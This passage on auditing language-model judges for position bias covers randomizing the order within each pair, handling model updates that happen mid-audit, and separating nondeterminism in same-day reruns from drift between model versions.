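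The auditor can protect the comparison between orders by running the two orders of each pair one after the other, with a coin flip for which goes first. If the model is updated during the audit, the same version will still judge both orders of nearly every pair. But the result can still mix the biases of two versions. If the update comes 30% of the way through a randomly ordered list of pairs, the audit estimates 0.3 times the old model's bias plus 0.7 times the new one's. If the fixed essays show a change, the auditor should analyse the pairs from before and after it separately or start again.

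Requesting a dated version of a model, where the provider offers one, makes updates less likely but doesn't make verdicts repeatable. Yorke's 21.2% comes from same-day runs of a dated version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. With an undated version, about 19% of outcomes changed between May and August. That is no more than the same-day figure, so these data show no sign that the undated model had changed. Without the same-day reruns, the 19% could easily have been mistaken for drift.
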